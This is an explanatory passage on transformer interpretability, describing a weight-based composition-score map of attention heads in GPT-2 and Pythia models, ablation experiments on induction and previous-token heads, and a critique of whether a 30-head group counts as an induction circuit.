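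Previous-token heads also fail the induction screen, although the textbook circuit depends on them. This is unsurprising, since the screen is meant to find only induction heads. Xu found eight or nine strong previous-token heads in each model. Removing them reduced accuracy to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE. The random-removal figures are identical to the ones given for the much smaller induction circuits, so they may not come from properly matched controls.

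### Finding a group of heads from the weights

Testing heads separately can also understate their combined effect. In a small model that Xu trained to retrieve code words, removing the most important of four heads lowered accuracy from 84% to 60%, while removing all four lowered it to 15%. In a larger model, it is difficult to know which heads to group.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang groups a transformer's components by their weights, without running the model. Wang starts from the 2021 composition score, which measures how much one component reads from the directions another writes to, and calculates it for every possible connection in seven models, including those to and from individual MLP units. The main test of the map uses only the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2.

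Wang derives an exact chance level for the score. The residual stream in this model has 768 dimensions. The squares of a random direction's 768 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/768. The squared cosine between that direction and any fixed one has the same average. The squared composition score is a weighted average of such squared cosines, and the weights depend on how strongly the heads use each direction. If the two heads' directions were unrelated, the squared score would average exactly 1/768 whatever the weights, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

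In a randomly initialised model, pairs of heads score at chance level. In the trained GPT-2, almost half of all possible connections score well above it, and many others score well below. Counting every connection that scores better than chance would therefore link nearly all the heads together.

To find unusually strong links, Wang compares each score with those of other connections that have the same kind of composition and span the same number of layers:

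z = (score − median score) ÷ (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The factor of 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. If the median score is 0.05 and the denominator is 0.01, a connection that scores 0.09 has a z of 4. The cut-off was about 3, set so that no more than 5% of the links should be false positives. Of 28,512 possible connections between heads, 1,051 passed.

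A standard algorithm then divided the heads into five groups of 19 to 38 heads, with more links inside the groups than the heads' total numbers of links would predict. The algorithm is partly random, but all ten runs put the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in the same group. In the version that Wang tested, this group had 30 heads, including a previous-token head that was the strongest K-composition source for all five induction heads.

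### Removing the group

Wang tested the group on 32 texts, each a block of 128 random tokens written twice. The copying gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, which was 12.40 nats for the intact model. Wang replaced each removed head's output with an average and compared the result with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer:

| Heads removed | Number | Copying gain lost | Random sets (median) |
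|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Previous-token head and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Removing the previous-token head or the other 24 heads separately had little effect, but removing them together took away almost three quarters of the gain (fourth row). The 24 probably include heads that can replace the previous-token head, so the model loses the ability to match only when all of them are removed.

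MLP units contribute too. Wang ranked them by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads and removed the top 1,000, or 2.7% of the total. This reduced the gain by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random units. Removing only the top 100 reduced it by less than 1%, so their contribution is spread over many units.

The five induction heads look less important when measured by their share of the gain than they would on other measures. Removing them raises the loss on the second block from 0.21 to 7.65, so the typical probability of the right token falls from 81% to about 0.05%. Removing the whole group lowers it to about 0.0008%. The extra heads account for a third of the gain in nats but almost none of the drop in probability. This may also help explain why Xu's circuits of three or four heads looked nearly complete, since accuracy can reach zero while the model still gives the right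 token far more probability than chance.

### Is a group of thirty heads a circuit?

If an induction circuit is all the parts that together produce induction, a group of thirty heads isn't too large to be one. But Wang's experiment shows only that the model needs something in the group. The thirty heads are 21% of the model's total, and many could be included only because they connect to useful heads, without contributing to induction themselves. Removing the group also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for removing the five induction heads, so the group evidently has other functions too.

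The boundary came from the weights, but Wang chose to remove the group that contained the induction heads and never removed the other four. Removing random sets of heads is a weak substitute for removing another group, because random sets split up heads that work together and a group keeps them together. Ranking heads by their attention patterns might also work as well as the map. The obvious comparison is with the 30 heads that have the highest induction and previous-token scores.

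In GPT-2 medium, a group of 47 heads out of 384 accounted for 93.4% of the gain, while the five strongest induction heads accounted for only 4.7% and random sets for 2.0%. The groups were much larger in larger models. The one in Pythia-2.8B has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing it eliminated 97.1% of the gain, but so many of its heads shared layers that the matched random sets had to include half the group. Removing those sets eliminated 90.5%, which suggests that removing far fewer heads than the whole group would stop the copying. Removing random sets drawn entirely from outside the group eliminated 2.9%.

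Another experiment in the same study shows that a large effect on copying reveals little by itself. Wang used the map to choose two directions in the residual stream and deleted them at every layer. This removed 82 to 96% of the copying gain in six models, whereas deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. But deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. In the three Pythia models the increase was at least 8 nats, so the deletion had ruined nearly everything those models could do.

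To support the claim that the thirty heads form a circuit, researchers would need to show that the heads together are sufficient for copying, then remove them one at a time, checking after each removal whether the rest are still sufficient. For now, the group is better described as a part of the model that contains much of the induction circuit.
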